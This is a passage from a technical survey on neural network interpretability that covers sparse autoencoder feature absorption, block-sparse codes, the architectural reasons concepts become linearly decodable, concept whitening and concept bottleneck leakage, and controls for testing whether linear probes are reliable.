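SAEs often lack a single unit for a concept because their training rewards short descriptions of activation vectors, whether or not these match human categories. In the simplest case, several units each cover part of a concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found an example of this when they trained probes to detect the phrase "living room" in English texts and tested them on French translations. One SAE unit had an AUC of 0.99 on English but 0.64 on French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Training on the English examples could not have identified the French unit that the probe also needed.

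Irrelevant units explained less of the probes' drop in AUC on the changed inputs. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight units by the relevance of their descriptions, then kept only the top one. This raised the AUC on those inputs by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 on another dataset, a small part of the drop.

Zhang and colleagues measured how the number of units needed to match a concept changes as the code becomes denser. They trained SAEs on DINOv3's activations for ten classes of photographs and on text embeddings of restaurant and business reviews with one to five stars. They ranked the units by F1 and predicted a concept only when the best N units were all active.

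In very sparse codes, one unit usually did best, because units that covered different parts of a concept were seldom active together. At intermediate sparsity, a combination of a few units did best. Each added unit removed false alarms, until the combination began to miss real cases. In dense codes, many units were active for many different inputs, so it took more of them to single out the concept. The rank correlation between the number of active units and the best number to combine, N, was between 0.76 and 0.82.

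These counts may differ from the number of units a linear probe needs, because Zhang and colleagues required all the chosen units to be active, while a linear probe can add the activations of units that are active at different times. For example, if one unit responds to "living room" in English and another responds to it in French, requiring both to be active would miss nearly every case, but adding their activations would detect the concept in either language.

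Their results also show that a single SAE unit can detect a concept poorly even when a linear classifier on the raw activations separates it easily. Tench, a kind of fish, was the photographic class that the linear classifier separated with the fewest errors. Yet in one ReLU SAE, the best single unit for tench had an F1 of only 0.446, and a combination of five reached 0.768. Single top-k units tended to do better. For 12 of the 15 concepts, the best score in any SAE came from a single top-k unit, whose boundary can be more complicated because the unit competes with others.

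### General units that lose specific cases

In feature absorption, a unit for a general concept stays inactive in cases that a more specific unit covers. The sparsity rule causes this. Suppose a network represents "starts with s" and "the word snake" along two perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word "snake" activates both at strength 1. A faithful code would use two units, with a total activation of 2. An SAE can instead point its snake unit along the diagonal between the two directions. That unit alone, at strength √2 ≈ 1.41, then produces the same reconstruction with fewer active units and a smaller L1 penalty, while the "starts with s" unit stays inactive for "snake".

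Zhang and colleagues looked for absorption in 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, using a spelling task from Chanin and colleagues' *A is for Absorption*. In one top-k SAE, the main unit for the letter s missed 682 tokens that begin with it. On 306 of these, another unit, which responds to the fragment "st", was active. That unit also responded to tokens such as "estanding", so it was not simply a more specific version of the first. In nearly all cases, the absorbing unit was active on tokens outside the general unit's range, and on average about half of its tokens did not begin with the relevant letter. A probe that gives such a unit a positive weight recovers the missed tokens but adds false alarms.

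Absorption can also be spread across many units. In some SAEs, the absorbing units mostly represented single words or stems. Each accounted for only about 1% of the cases the general unit missed, but together they accounted for 50–71%.

This can cancel the advantage that a sparse code should have when labels are scarce. Suppose a general unit covers 60% of a concept's cases, and 100 specific units cover 0.4% each. A probe on the code has to learn a weight for each specific unit from examples that activate it. With 50 positive examples, a given specific unit has only an 18% chance of being activated by any of them. The examples would therefore provide no evidence about most of these units, and the probe would miss about a third of the concept's cases. A raw probe avoids this problem if the network stores the concept along one direction, since every positive example helps to locate that direction.

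In the top-k SAEs, the general unit's score was usually positive in the cases it missed, but other units scored higher and filled the k available places. Because each score is a weighted sum of the raw activations, a linear probe of the network could still detect the concept that the sparsity rule had removed from this unit. Denser codes have room for both units. From the sparsest codes Zhang and colleagues tested to denser ones, the chance that the general unit was active alongside the specific one rose from 41% to 91% and then 99%. In the densest codes, however, the general unit also became active for many unrelated tokens. A probe can subtract unrelated responses but cannot restore a unit that the sparsity rule has set to zero, which may help explain why Kantamneni and colleagues got their best probes from SAEs with many active units.

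### Features that need more than one direction

An SAE also poorly represents features with several dimensions, such as the weekday circle. It describes each feature by a direction and a strength, so it needs many units to cover a circle, each responding to a short arc. Fel and colleagues illustrate this with InceptionV1, an older image classifier whose early layers detect curves. In both the network and an SAE, each curve-detecting unit responds to a narrow range of orientations.

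A block-sparse code groups the directions into blocks of b. If zg is the list of activations in block g, the code keeps the k blocks with the largest lengths ‖zg‖ and sets the others to zero. The values within an active block can be positive or negative and need not be sparse. The length of zg indicates how strongly the feature is present, and its direction indicates which version of the feature it is, such as the orientation of a curve. In InceptionV1, one block covered curves of every orientation.

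Suppose a layer represents a curve with orientation θ by the values (cos θ, sin θ), and the absence of a curve by (0, 0). A linear probe of these two values cannot detect "a curve is present", because opposite orientations give opposite readings, which average to the reading for no curve. The length of the vector detects the concept perfectly, since it is 1 for every curve and 0 otherwise. An ordinary SAE could represent the curve with four units, ReLU(cos θ), ReLU(−cos θ), ReLU(sin θ) and ReLU(−sin θ), whose sum is at least 1 for every curve and 0 otherwise. A linear probe on all four units would therefore detect curves that any single unit would miss.

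Fel and colleagues first tested block-sparse codes on artificial data made by adding up points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres. The best-matching block explained 93–97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary top-k SAE. In DINOv3, the blocks used between two and four dimensions on average, even when 16 were available. For each ImageNet class, Fel and colleagues then selected the one block or SAE unit that detected it best. Blocks had higher F1 scores at every level of sparsity, and the difference grew with block size.

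This last test compares single detectors, and a block can use several directions while an SAE unit has only one. The result therefore does not show that a linear probe on all the blocks would beat one on all the SAE units or on the raw activations. One block can replace many SAE units in detecting "a curve at any orientation", but a narrow SAE unit may already be a good detector for "a curve that opens to the left". Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would suit language models poorly, where features may form hierarchies or change over the course of a text.

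## Layer structures that favour or hinder linear concepts

Researchers add a sparse autoencoder after training, but a network's own components also affect how its layers store features. Some of these effects follow from a layer's equations, while others depend on how training shapes the layer and can only be found by experiment.

### Skip connections

A block of layers with a skip connection adds its output to its input:

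h′ = h + F(h).

A block with a skip connection outputs h′ = h + F(h). If h contains a feature along direction d at strength z, the term zd is still part of h′. A linear probe with weights w applied after the block gives w · h + w · F(h), which is the same as its output before the block whenever F(h) is perpendicular to w. Without the skip connection, the block outputs only F(h), and the feature is preserved only if the block copies it, usually into a new direction.

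A block can also output −zd and erase the feature, so the equation doesn't guarantee that the feature survives. Both outcomes seem to occur in transformers, which have skip connections throughout. Lee and colleagues report that linear probes for places and dates stop improving about halfway through the network. For sentiment, both probe accuracy and the effect of adding the sentiment direction to the activations peak in the middle layers and then decline.

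A skip connection preserves non-linear formats just as well as linear ones. In the bishops example, it would carry both square colours forward, and "different colours" would become linearly decodable only once some block computed the answer and added it along a new direction. Skip connections can therefore explain why a probe direction might work in several layers, but not why the feature had a direction. Comparing the two small-board chess agents can't show how much skip connections matter in practice, because the agents also differed in other ways.

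### Functions that act on single units

A ReLU's effect on a feature depends on the feature's direction relative to the units. Suppose feature A has direction (1, 1) and feature B has direction (1, −1). Before the ReLU, linear probes can recover both strengths, since A's is half the sum of the two units and B's is half the difference. If both features are present at strength 1, the vector is (2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. If only B is present, at strength 2, the vector is (2, −2), which the ReLU also turns into (2, 0). Because the two outputs are identical, no probe, linear or nonlinear, can detect from them whether A is present.

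If each of the two features had its own unit and feature strengths were never negative, the ReLU would preserve both features. A network that needs both after a ReLU therefore benefits from aligning them with units or spreading them over more units. There is no comparable benefit where no such function acts, because multiplying the activations h by any invertible matrix A and changing the next layer's weights from W to WA⁻¹ leaves the network's output the same (WA⁻¹Ah = Wh).

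The ReLU's equation favours alignment with single units, but alignment in experiments is only partial. Gurnee and colleagues found that detecting each word pair they studied took several units, even directly after the activation function. SoLU, which makes units compete, did not improve single-unit detection in chess.

### Normalisation can make a concept linear

Many networks rescale the activation vector between blocks. In its simplest form, normalisation divides the vector by its length:

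N(h) = h / ‖h‖.

The direction stays the same, but the divisor differs between inputs, so the operation is not linear. It can therefore make a concept linearly decodable that was not linearly decodable before. The table shows an example with three units, in which the concept is whether a statement is true.

| Statement | Before normalisation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
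| False | (1, 2, −2) | (0.33, 0.67, −0.67) |
| Also false | (1, −2, 2) | (0.33, −0.67, 0.67) |

Before normalisation, the true vector is the average of the two false ones. A linear probe's output for the true vector is therefore the average of its outputs for the false ones, so any probe that scores both false statements below its threshold also scores the true one below it. After normalisation, the first unit alone separates them, because it holds a constant 1 that shrinks more in longer vectors.

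In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) found this mechanism in a small transformer that they trained on sequences of two subject-attribute pairs. One such pair is "Churchill's nationality" followed by "British". In most sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A network that detects a wrong first attribute can therefore lower its confidence in the correct answer for the second.

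In a simplified version, the layer adds a signal for the attribute it predicts and subtracts one for the attribute in the input. The two signals cancel when the statement is true and leave a longer vector when it is false. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, for the pattern of weights that produces this, a linear probe can separate true from false statements at the attribute if normalisation is applied, but not otherwise.

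They then trained a one-layer network with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 99% true sequences. The network memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but a linear probe for truth began to work only after about 7,500. At the end of training, the probe worked on the vector after normalisation but performed at chance on the vector before it. When every training sequence was true, the probe never worked.

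Ravfogel and colleagues think the same mechanism is unlikely to operate in real language models. Linear probes separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and last layers of Llama-3-8B, but that experiment did not test whether normalisation was responsible. The small network does show that the position of a probe matters, because a probe of the vector just before normalisation could miss a concept that the next block can read linearly from the normalised vector.

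Gated recurrent units use another kind of rescaling. At each step, a GRU computes

hₜ = (1 − u) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + u ⊙ c,

where c is the new content, u is a list of gate values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies unit by unit. If the gate values fall from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001, the network stores each new symbol at about a tenth of the scale of the previous one. The equation permits this but does not require it, and in Csordás and colleagues' experiments small GRUs coded order by size while the largest used separate subspaces.

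### Why the final layer favours linear concepts

A language model turns its last activation vector into probabilities for the next token with the softmax function:

P(y | x) = e^(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ e^(f(x) · g(y′)).

Here x is the text so far, f(x) is the activation vector just before the output, and g(y) is a learned output vector for the token y. The sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. It cancels when we compare two tokens:

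ln [P(king | x) / P(queen | x)] = f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen)).

The right-hand side is a linear probe with weights g(king) − g(queen). If the model assigns "king" nine times the probability of "queen", the probe outputs ln 9 ≈ 2.2. The log-ratio of any two next-token probabilities is therefore linearly decodable at this layer, whatever the architecture of the earlier layers.

This does not yet make gender a single direction, since "man" and "woman" could differ along another direction. Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, define a concept by counterfactual pairs, which differ only in that concept. They connect the idea that such pairs share a direction with the ideas that a linear probe can measure the concept and that adding a vector can change it. In LLaMA-2, they found shared directions for several concepts. Lee and colleagues list gender,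 translation and the relation between a country and its capital among these concepts, but not the relation between a part and its whole.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) explain why the pairs' directions should line up in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. They assume that each token corresponds to a unique combination of yes-or-no concepts, and that a text determines some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word refers to royalty but leaves the gender open.

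Suppose that in every text that leaves gender open, the model gives the same odds of male to female for every pair of tokens. This is correct when the concepts are independent of one another. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences between the output vectors of two pairs, then

f(x) · Δ₁ = f(x) · Δ₂, and so f(x) · (Δ₁ − Δ₂) = 0,

for all such texts. Any difference between Δ₁ and Δ₂ is therefore perpendicular to the activation vectors of those texts, and within the space those vectors span, the two directions coincide. If male and female are equally likely, however, both products are zero. Neither Δ then has any component in that space, and the result says nothing useful about its direction.

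A separate argument covers texts that do settle the concept. Let f₁ be the activation vector when the text implies "male" and f₀ the vector when it implies "female". Training should make the wrong token in each pair very unlikely, which Jiang and colleagues express as minimising

e^(−Δ · f₁) + e^(Δ · f₀)

for each pair. Since f₁ and f₀ are the same for all pairs, every Δ solves the same classification problem. Gradient descent turns each one towards the direction that separates the two cases by the widest margin, so in the limit all the pairs' directions agree. The proof keeps f₁ and f₀ fixed, although both change when a real network trains. In simulations without this restriction, linear structure appeared even when the concepts depended on one another in random ways.

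These results apply only to some concepts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no matching pair of tokens, and that one pair of tokens can differ in several concepts.

A model's output probabilities do not determine the angles between concepts. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the output vectors can be multiplied by an invertible matrix, and the activation vectors by its inverse transpose, without changing any probability. This can change the angles, but linear probes can still extract everything they could before. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports a related theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property of this kind holds either in every model with the same output probabilities or in none.

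Lee and colleagues stress that the theory of Park and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues covers only the final layer. If h is an earlier activation vector and F is the rest of the network up to the output, the comparison between two tokens becomes F(h) · Δ. Because F contains nonlinear functions such as ReLU, F(h) · Δ is generally not a weighted sum of the entries of h. If the two ReLU units of the bishops example came just before the output, the answer would be linear in the final layer's activations but not in those one layer earlier. Even the last normalisation can make this difference, as in the one-layer transformer that Ravfogel and colleagues trained.

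### Aligning units with labelled concepts

Some designers build a layer to hold chosen concepts instead of relying on ordinary training to produce a convenient format. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replaced one normalisation layer of an image network with a module that computes

Qᵀ W (h − μ).

μ is the average activation vector. W is a whitening matrix, which makes the outputs uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. Q is a rotation that places chosen concepts on the first few axes.

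For example, suppose that two units each have a variance of 1 after subtracting the mean, and that their correlation is 0.8. The vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so they point in similar directions. The variance is 1.8 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 0.2 along the diagonal (1, −1). Whitening divides each vector's coordinate along a diagonal by the square root of the variance along that diagonal. In diagonal coordinates, the two vectors become (1.58, 1.58) and (1.58, −1.58), which are perpendicular. A 45-degree rotation then places them on separate axes at (2.24, 0) and (0, 2.24).

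Training alternates between two objectives. Most batches train the network to classify images while Q stays fixed. After every 20 batches, the procedure adjusts Q to increase

Σⱼ (average of qⱼ · W(h − μ) over the example images of concept j),

where qⱼ is the axis for concept j and all the axes stay perpendicular. The concept images can come from a separate dataset, so the main dataset needs no concept labels.

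Chen and colleagues took trained networks and trained them further for one pass through Places365, a collection of scene photographs. For each run they chose three of 80 concepts, such as "person" or "bed".

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy with concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

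The small effect on accuracy is unsurprising, because the module constrains only three of the layer's axes and keeps the rest. In a ResNet-18 with seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between images of different concepts was 0.05, compared with about 0.74 in the ordinary network. Divided by the similarity between images of the same concept, these figures were 0.35 and 0.94.

These scores do not show that the concepts became more linearly decodable. If every activation vector contains a large shared component, all cosine similarities are high, but a linear probe can cancel that component with its constant b. Whitening and rotation are invertible if no direction has zero variance, so when the network's weights are fixed, the best linear probe does equally well before and after the module. Retraining the network may change how well the best probe does, but Chen and colleagues did not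 compare such probes. Their module mainly helps someone who wants to read a concept from one axis.

Chen and colleagues state that the module does not force the network to learn the concepts. When they placed it in the second layer, the images highest on the "airplane" axis showed white or grey objects on blue backgrounds. When they placed it in the 16th layer, the highest images matched the intended concept. A labelled axis can therefore represent only the nearest feature to the concept that the layer computes.

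### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction from the concepts alone. One part of the network gives each concept a score aᵢ between 0 and 1, and a linear classifier turns the list of scores a into an output:

a = f(x), y = Wᵀa.

In the version with human labels, training the first part minimises the cross-entropy between its scores and the labels, which is low when correct labels get high scores. Training the classifier then minimises the cross-entropy between its output and the correct class. Koh and colleagues popularised this design in 2020. Some versions train both parts together on a weighted sum of the two losses.

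Joint training can make a network compute a concept it would not otherwise have used, because the concept loss rewards the computation whether or not it helps the main task. A bottleneck on a frozen network cannot change what the network computes. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) predicts each concept by applying one linear layer and a sigmoid to the frozen image embeddings of CLIP, a network that maps images and texts into a shared space. These predictors are linear probes, so they can detect only what CLIP already represents linearly.

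Panousis and Marcos also tested a version that needs no concept labels and scores a concept by the dot product of the image's embedding and the embedding of the concept's name. For 312 attributes of birds, such as "wing colour black", the name-based scores had an AUC of 0.54 with the smaller of two CLIP models, barely better than guessing, while the trained predictor reached 0.88. For 102 attributes of scenes, the figures were 0.75 and 0.95.

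To limit how many concepts contribute to each prediction, Panousis and Marcos learned a mask from the image embedding. It sets most concepts to zero, and a different set can remain active for each image. They tried three ways to make the mask sparse: an L1 penalty on its values, an L0 penalty on the number of non-zero values, and a Bernoulli version that learns each concept's probability of being active. They then calculated

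Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A),

where S is the share of inactive concepts, P is precision, the share of active concepts that the image's labels confirm, and A is classification accuracy. A low value for any of the three pulls the result down sharply. The table shows the settings with the highest Clarity on 200 bird species, with the larger CLIP model.

| Source of scores | Mask | Accuracy | Active concepts, of 312 | Precision | Clarity |
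|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept names | L1 | 68.8% | 8 | 17.5% | 0.37 |
| Concept names | L0 | 83.2% | 51 | 15.3% | 0.33 |
| Concept names | Bernoulli | 76.4% | 14 | 18.2% | 0.38 |
| Trained predictor | L1 | 77.3% | 18 | 47.4% | 0.67 |
| Trained predictor | L0 | 80.0% | 49 | 33.9% | 0.56 |
| Trained predictor | Bernoulli | 77.5% | 11 | 53.8% | 0.72 |

The most accurate classifier used the wrong concepts most often. Of about 51 active concepts per image, about eight matched the labels. Two birds that Panousis and Marcos show as examples have 28 and 30 attributes, so choosing concepts at random would give a precision of about 9%. They describe a flexibility–interpretability trade-off, in which a model can stay accurate by using concept scores that help to identify the species but do not measure the concepts they are named after.

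A classifier can easily use the name-based scores to identify species even if the names are wrong. Each score is a different weighted sum of the image embedding, so 312 of them preserve a lot of information about the image. For example, the classifier can learn that a certain species scores high on "red bill" even if the bird doesn't have a red bill.

Sparsity alone does not prevent this, since the name-based L1 model used only eight concepts per image and still had a precision of 17.5%. Within a given model, however, a stricter mask generally raised precision. Ordinary accuracy over all 312 labels does not reveal the problem, because a model that marks every concept as absent labels about 90% of them correctly.

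The comparison with an ordinary bottleneck is less clear than Panousis and Marcos suggest. That model, which used human labels and no learned mask, had 61.7% accuracy, 65.3% precision and 93.6% of its concepts inactive. The paper reports a Clarity of 0.63 for it, but the paper's formula gives 0.71, almost the same as the best masked model's score. The mask raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points and lowered precision by about 12, a milder form of the same trade-off.

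In a user study, 50 people each saw the active concepts for 30 images and judged whether the model had classified each image correctly. Average trust in a model correlated at 0.97 with Clarity, 0.94 with precision and −0.47 with accuracy. The reported p-values imply that these correlations were calculated from only eight models. The study also did not measure how well people could tell a model's correct answers from its mistakes.

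### Information that leaks through a concept unit

A concept unit can predict its label perfectly and still contain other information. Suppose two species both have black wings, and a unit for "black wings" outputs 0.9 for one and 0.7 for the other. Both values count as "yes", so the unit is right every time, but the classifier can tell the species apart by checking whether the value exceeds 0.8.

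*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this as task leakage, which occurs when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y).

C is the true concept, Ĉ is the network's version of it, Y is the class, and I is the mutual information between two variables, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. In the example, the true concept is the same for both species, so I(C; Y) is 0 bits. The unit's output fully determines the species, so I(Ĉ; Y) is 1 bit. Leakage can also occur between concepts, when the unit for one concept reveals more about another concept than the true labels would.

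A probe score can't detect leakage, because it measures only whether the concept is present in the unit's output. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four bottleneck designs on both kinds of leakage. A leakage value of 0 means the predicted concepts contain no more information than the true ones.

| Design | Leakage about the class | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
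| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

A concept embedding model gives each concept a vector instead of one number, which leaves more room for other information. Its higher leakage is consistent with the criticism, reported in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), that such models amplify leakage. The measurements come from one training run per design, so small differences mean little.

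The energy-based model's result is also misleading because, as *Measuring What Matters* explains, the model predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts. Nothing leaks through the concept units because the prediction does not need to pass through them. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) nevertheless presents this design as a way to reduce leakage.

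### Routes around the layer

Other designs include such a route deliberately. The classifier receives both the concepts and a second, unrestricted vector ψ(x) computed from the image:

y = f(ĉ, ψ(x)).

This makes training less likely to push extra information into the concept units, but the prediction may then depend mostly on ψ(x), whose contents are unlabelled. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* counts information passing through ψ(x) as leakage too.

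An ordinary skip connection can have the same effect by accident. If a designer inserts a concept layer inside the block F in h′ = h + F(h), the original vector h still reaches the next block, so later layers can use everything in h without using the concept units. To make the prediction depend on the concepts, the designer has to place the layer after the addition, where all the information must pass through it.

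Researchers have proposed several remedies for leakage, based on different ideas about its cause:

- Hard bottlenecks round each concept score to 0 or 1 before the classifier reads it. In the example with two black-winged species, this removes the difference between 0.9 and 0.7.
- Information-bottleneck methods train each concept unit to keep what is needed to predict its label and as little else as possible.
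- Extra units without labels give the network somewhere else to put information that the listed concepts lack. Sawada and Nakamura proposed this because they attribute leakage to bottlenecks that are too small.
- Other methods separate the information about different concepts before it reaches the bottleneck, on the theory that leakage comes from entangled concepts.

Rounding does not remove all leakage. Under joint training, a network could set "red bill" to 1 for a species without a red bill if that helps to identify the bird. These errors would be visible in the labels, unlike the difference between 0.9 and 0.7, but they would still mislead someone reading the explanation.

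Stricter remedies also reduce accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. If two equally common species share every listed attribute, a classifier with perfect, leak-free concepts can only guess between them. Missing concepts may therefore explain part of the accuracy gap between strict and flexible bottlenecks.

### Starting from concepts the network already has

A designer who first finds a network's features can avoid asking for concepts it does not represent. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings with the usual reconstruction loss and L1 penalty. They named each unit after whichever of 20,000 common English words had the text embedding closest to the unit's dictionary direction. They then froze the autoencoder and trained a linear classifier on its units, minimising cross-entropy plus an L1 penalty on the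 classifier's weights.

The same frozen units were used for four classification datasets, including ImageNet and Places365. Training the classifier cannot change the units, so it cannot add information to them, but a unit may already respond to more than its name suggests. In a user study, people found the units' top images more consistent than those of CLIP's own units, but consistency was lower for units whose directions matched their names less closely.

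Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, applied a similar method to patches of an image instead of whole images, so that each concept has a location. Their autoencoder minimises

Σⱼ ‖F − decoder(first lⱼ units of the code)‖²,

where F is the patch's activation vector and the lengths lⱼ increase. The first few units must reconstruct the patch as well as possible on their own, so they tend to learn broad concepts, and later units add detail. On an ImageNet measure of how consistently a concept responds to the same thing, CFM scored 0.465, compared with 0.295 for an earlier method. Wittenmayer and colleagues report that its performance was competitive with ordinary networks on classification, about equal on segmentation, and similar to that of its own underlying model on image captioning.

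These methods help to read existing features but cannot add a concept that the network lacks. A jointly trained bottleneck can add one, but its success is little evidence about the original network. If researchers retrained the 4×5 chess agent with a unit for check, a linear probe would probably detect check easily. That would show that this kind of network can learn to compute check when training rewards it, but not whether the original agent ever computed it.

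## Testing whether probes are reliable across architectures

Suppose a linear probe for check is 95% accurate in one chess network and 85% accurate in another. The gap may come from differences in the probed layers' width, scale or position in the network, or in how well the two networks play, rather than from how linearly each represents check.

A wider layer gives the probe more weights. By Cover's function-counting theorem, a probe with 4,000 weights can fit every possible labelling of 3,000 positions in general position, while a probe with 1,000 weights can fit almost none of those labellings.

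The scale of a network's activations matters when a probe is trained with a penalty on its weights. If one network's activations are ten times as large as another's, its probe needs weights only a tenth as large, so the same L1 coefficient gives a penalty a tenth as large. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, found that activation sizes differed so much between language models that adding vectors of equal length had different effects. Rescaling every unit to the same variance before fitting removes the advantage of larger activations. Leask and Al Moubayed instead write a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten of the model's own activation vectors. Affine changes to the activation space, including rescaling, don't affect such probes.

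Software can also return activations from different points in the calculation. Mamba is a state-space model, a kind of recurrent network that updates a running state as it reads. Each Mamba block returns its output and the residual stream separately, before adding them. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) found that the returned stream differed from the true one by 31% in the middle layers and over 90% at either end of the network. An experimenter who probes one and edits the other is studying two different quantities.

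Probe results can also differ because of task performance. Jiang found that probes could read the type of the innermost open bracket from small networks trained to track it, but not from networks trained only to track depth. In a check with 1.4-billion-parameter models, this difference disappeared when Jiang compared models with equal task accuracy.

### Control labels and untrained networks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily a probe can learn labels that have no linguistic meaning. They used ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these labels only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They then calculated

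selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels.

A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on real labels and 71.2% accurate on control labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer was 97.3% and 92.8% accurate, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task, but it let the probe learn nearly any set of labels for words.

Control labels have to follow a rule that carries over to new inputs. Hammersborg and Strümke's random labels did not, so their probes could score only about 0 on new positions. A better control for chess would give a random label to each of the 3,612 legal placements of the two kings. Most placements in a test set would also occur in training, so a probe could score well by memorising their labels.

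Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo's layers with an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's trained word vectors as input. The table shows the linear probe's results.

| Layer | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Judged by accuracy alone, probes on layer 2 are barely better than probes on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained network rely on word identity, which is harder to read from layer 2, so a probe there must use something the network learned. Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that trained networks clearly beat untrained ones when the probe was trained on fewer labels. On the harder task of predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, the untrained network did worse even with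 all the labels, scoring 79.9% compared with 89.7% for layer 1 and 84.5% for layer 2.

Selectivity can also be misleading because activations may contain the information needed to predict even random labels, as *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out. If a layer preserves word identity well, control accuracy will be high even with a simple probe. An architecture whose skip connections carry the input forward could therefore look less selective without representing the real concept any worse. Reporting both the concept and control accuracies is safer than reporting only their difference.

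Another option is to measure how easily a probe can learn a concept. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by how few bits are needed to use it to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe itself. A simpler version plots accuracy against the number of training labels.

The best control for a probe depends on which shortcut could raise its score. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying a model's internal state from a chain of reasoning into another run would recover the right answer. States from early in the chain recovered it more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis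 scored higher than this control, with an average AUC difference of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Each architecture also needs its own untrained baseline. In *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) measured how evenly a text's activation vectors spread over the available directions. With random weights, the average spread at the output was three to nine times as large in state-space models and hybrids, which combine recurrence with attention, as in transformers, but with trained weights, transformers had the larger spread. An untrained transformer would therefore be a poor baseline for a trained state-space model such as Mamba. Probe scores can be misleading without any baseline, since probes of the untrained 6×6 chess agent could detect two concepts.

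### Accurate probes for the wrong concept

A probe can pass these tests and still detect something that merely accompanies the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, studied this in ResNet-50, using 148 kinds of object such as horses, cars and buildings. For each kind, they trained a standard probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. The layer they probed had so many units that every probe classified all its training images correctly.

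They then built a decoy for each probe. For horses, they collected 50 images without horses that the standard probe had flagged as containing them, then trained a second probe to separate these from other images without horses. Although their training images contained no examples of the concepts, the decoys averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the standard probes. The average cosine similarity between a probe and its decoy was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for sinks and toilets.

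The decoys show that a probe can be fairly accurate without being trained on examples of the concept, but they don't show that the standard probes fail to detect it. Images wrongly flagged as horses might show cows, which also have legs and fur. According to the paper's algorithm, both probes also used the same 50 negative images, and chance features of those images would make the two directions more alike.

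The test with shifted data is more direct. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random scenes that did not contain the object, and called the probes' accuracy on these images "hard accuracy". They also calculated a segmentation score, the share of positive contributions to a probe's output that comes from inside the object's outline. The table includes probes trained to match these outlines and "pooled" probes, which use the same weights everywhere in the image.

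| Probe | Normal accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Standard, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Outline | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Outline, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the standard probe lost most of its advantage when the background was no longer informative. Some of the loss may come from the network, since pasted images don't look like the photographs it was trained on. The segmentation score also needs a baseline, because evidence spread evenly over an image would get a score equal to the share of the image the object fills.

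The third proposed measure is robustness to changes that leave the concept in place, such as flipping the image or removing its colour. If v is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and Δ is the resulting change in the activation vector, robustness is

1 − average of |v · Δ| / ‖Δ‖.

Scores on this measure are hard to compare across layers. In a layer with 10,000 units, a random direction would score about 0.992, because it is nearly perpendicular to almost any change. The standard probe scored 0.938 for changed backgrounds. A meaningless direction can therefore look more robust than a useful probe, especially in a wide layer.

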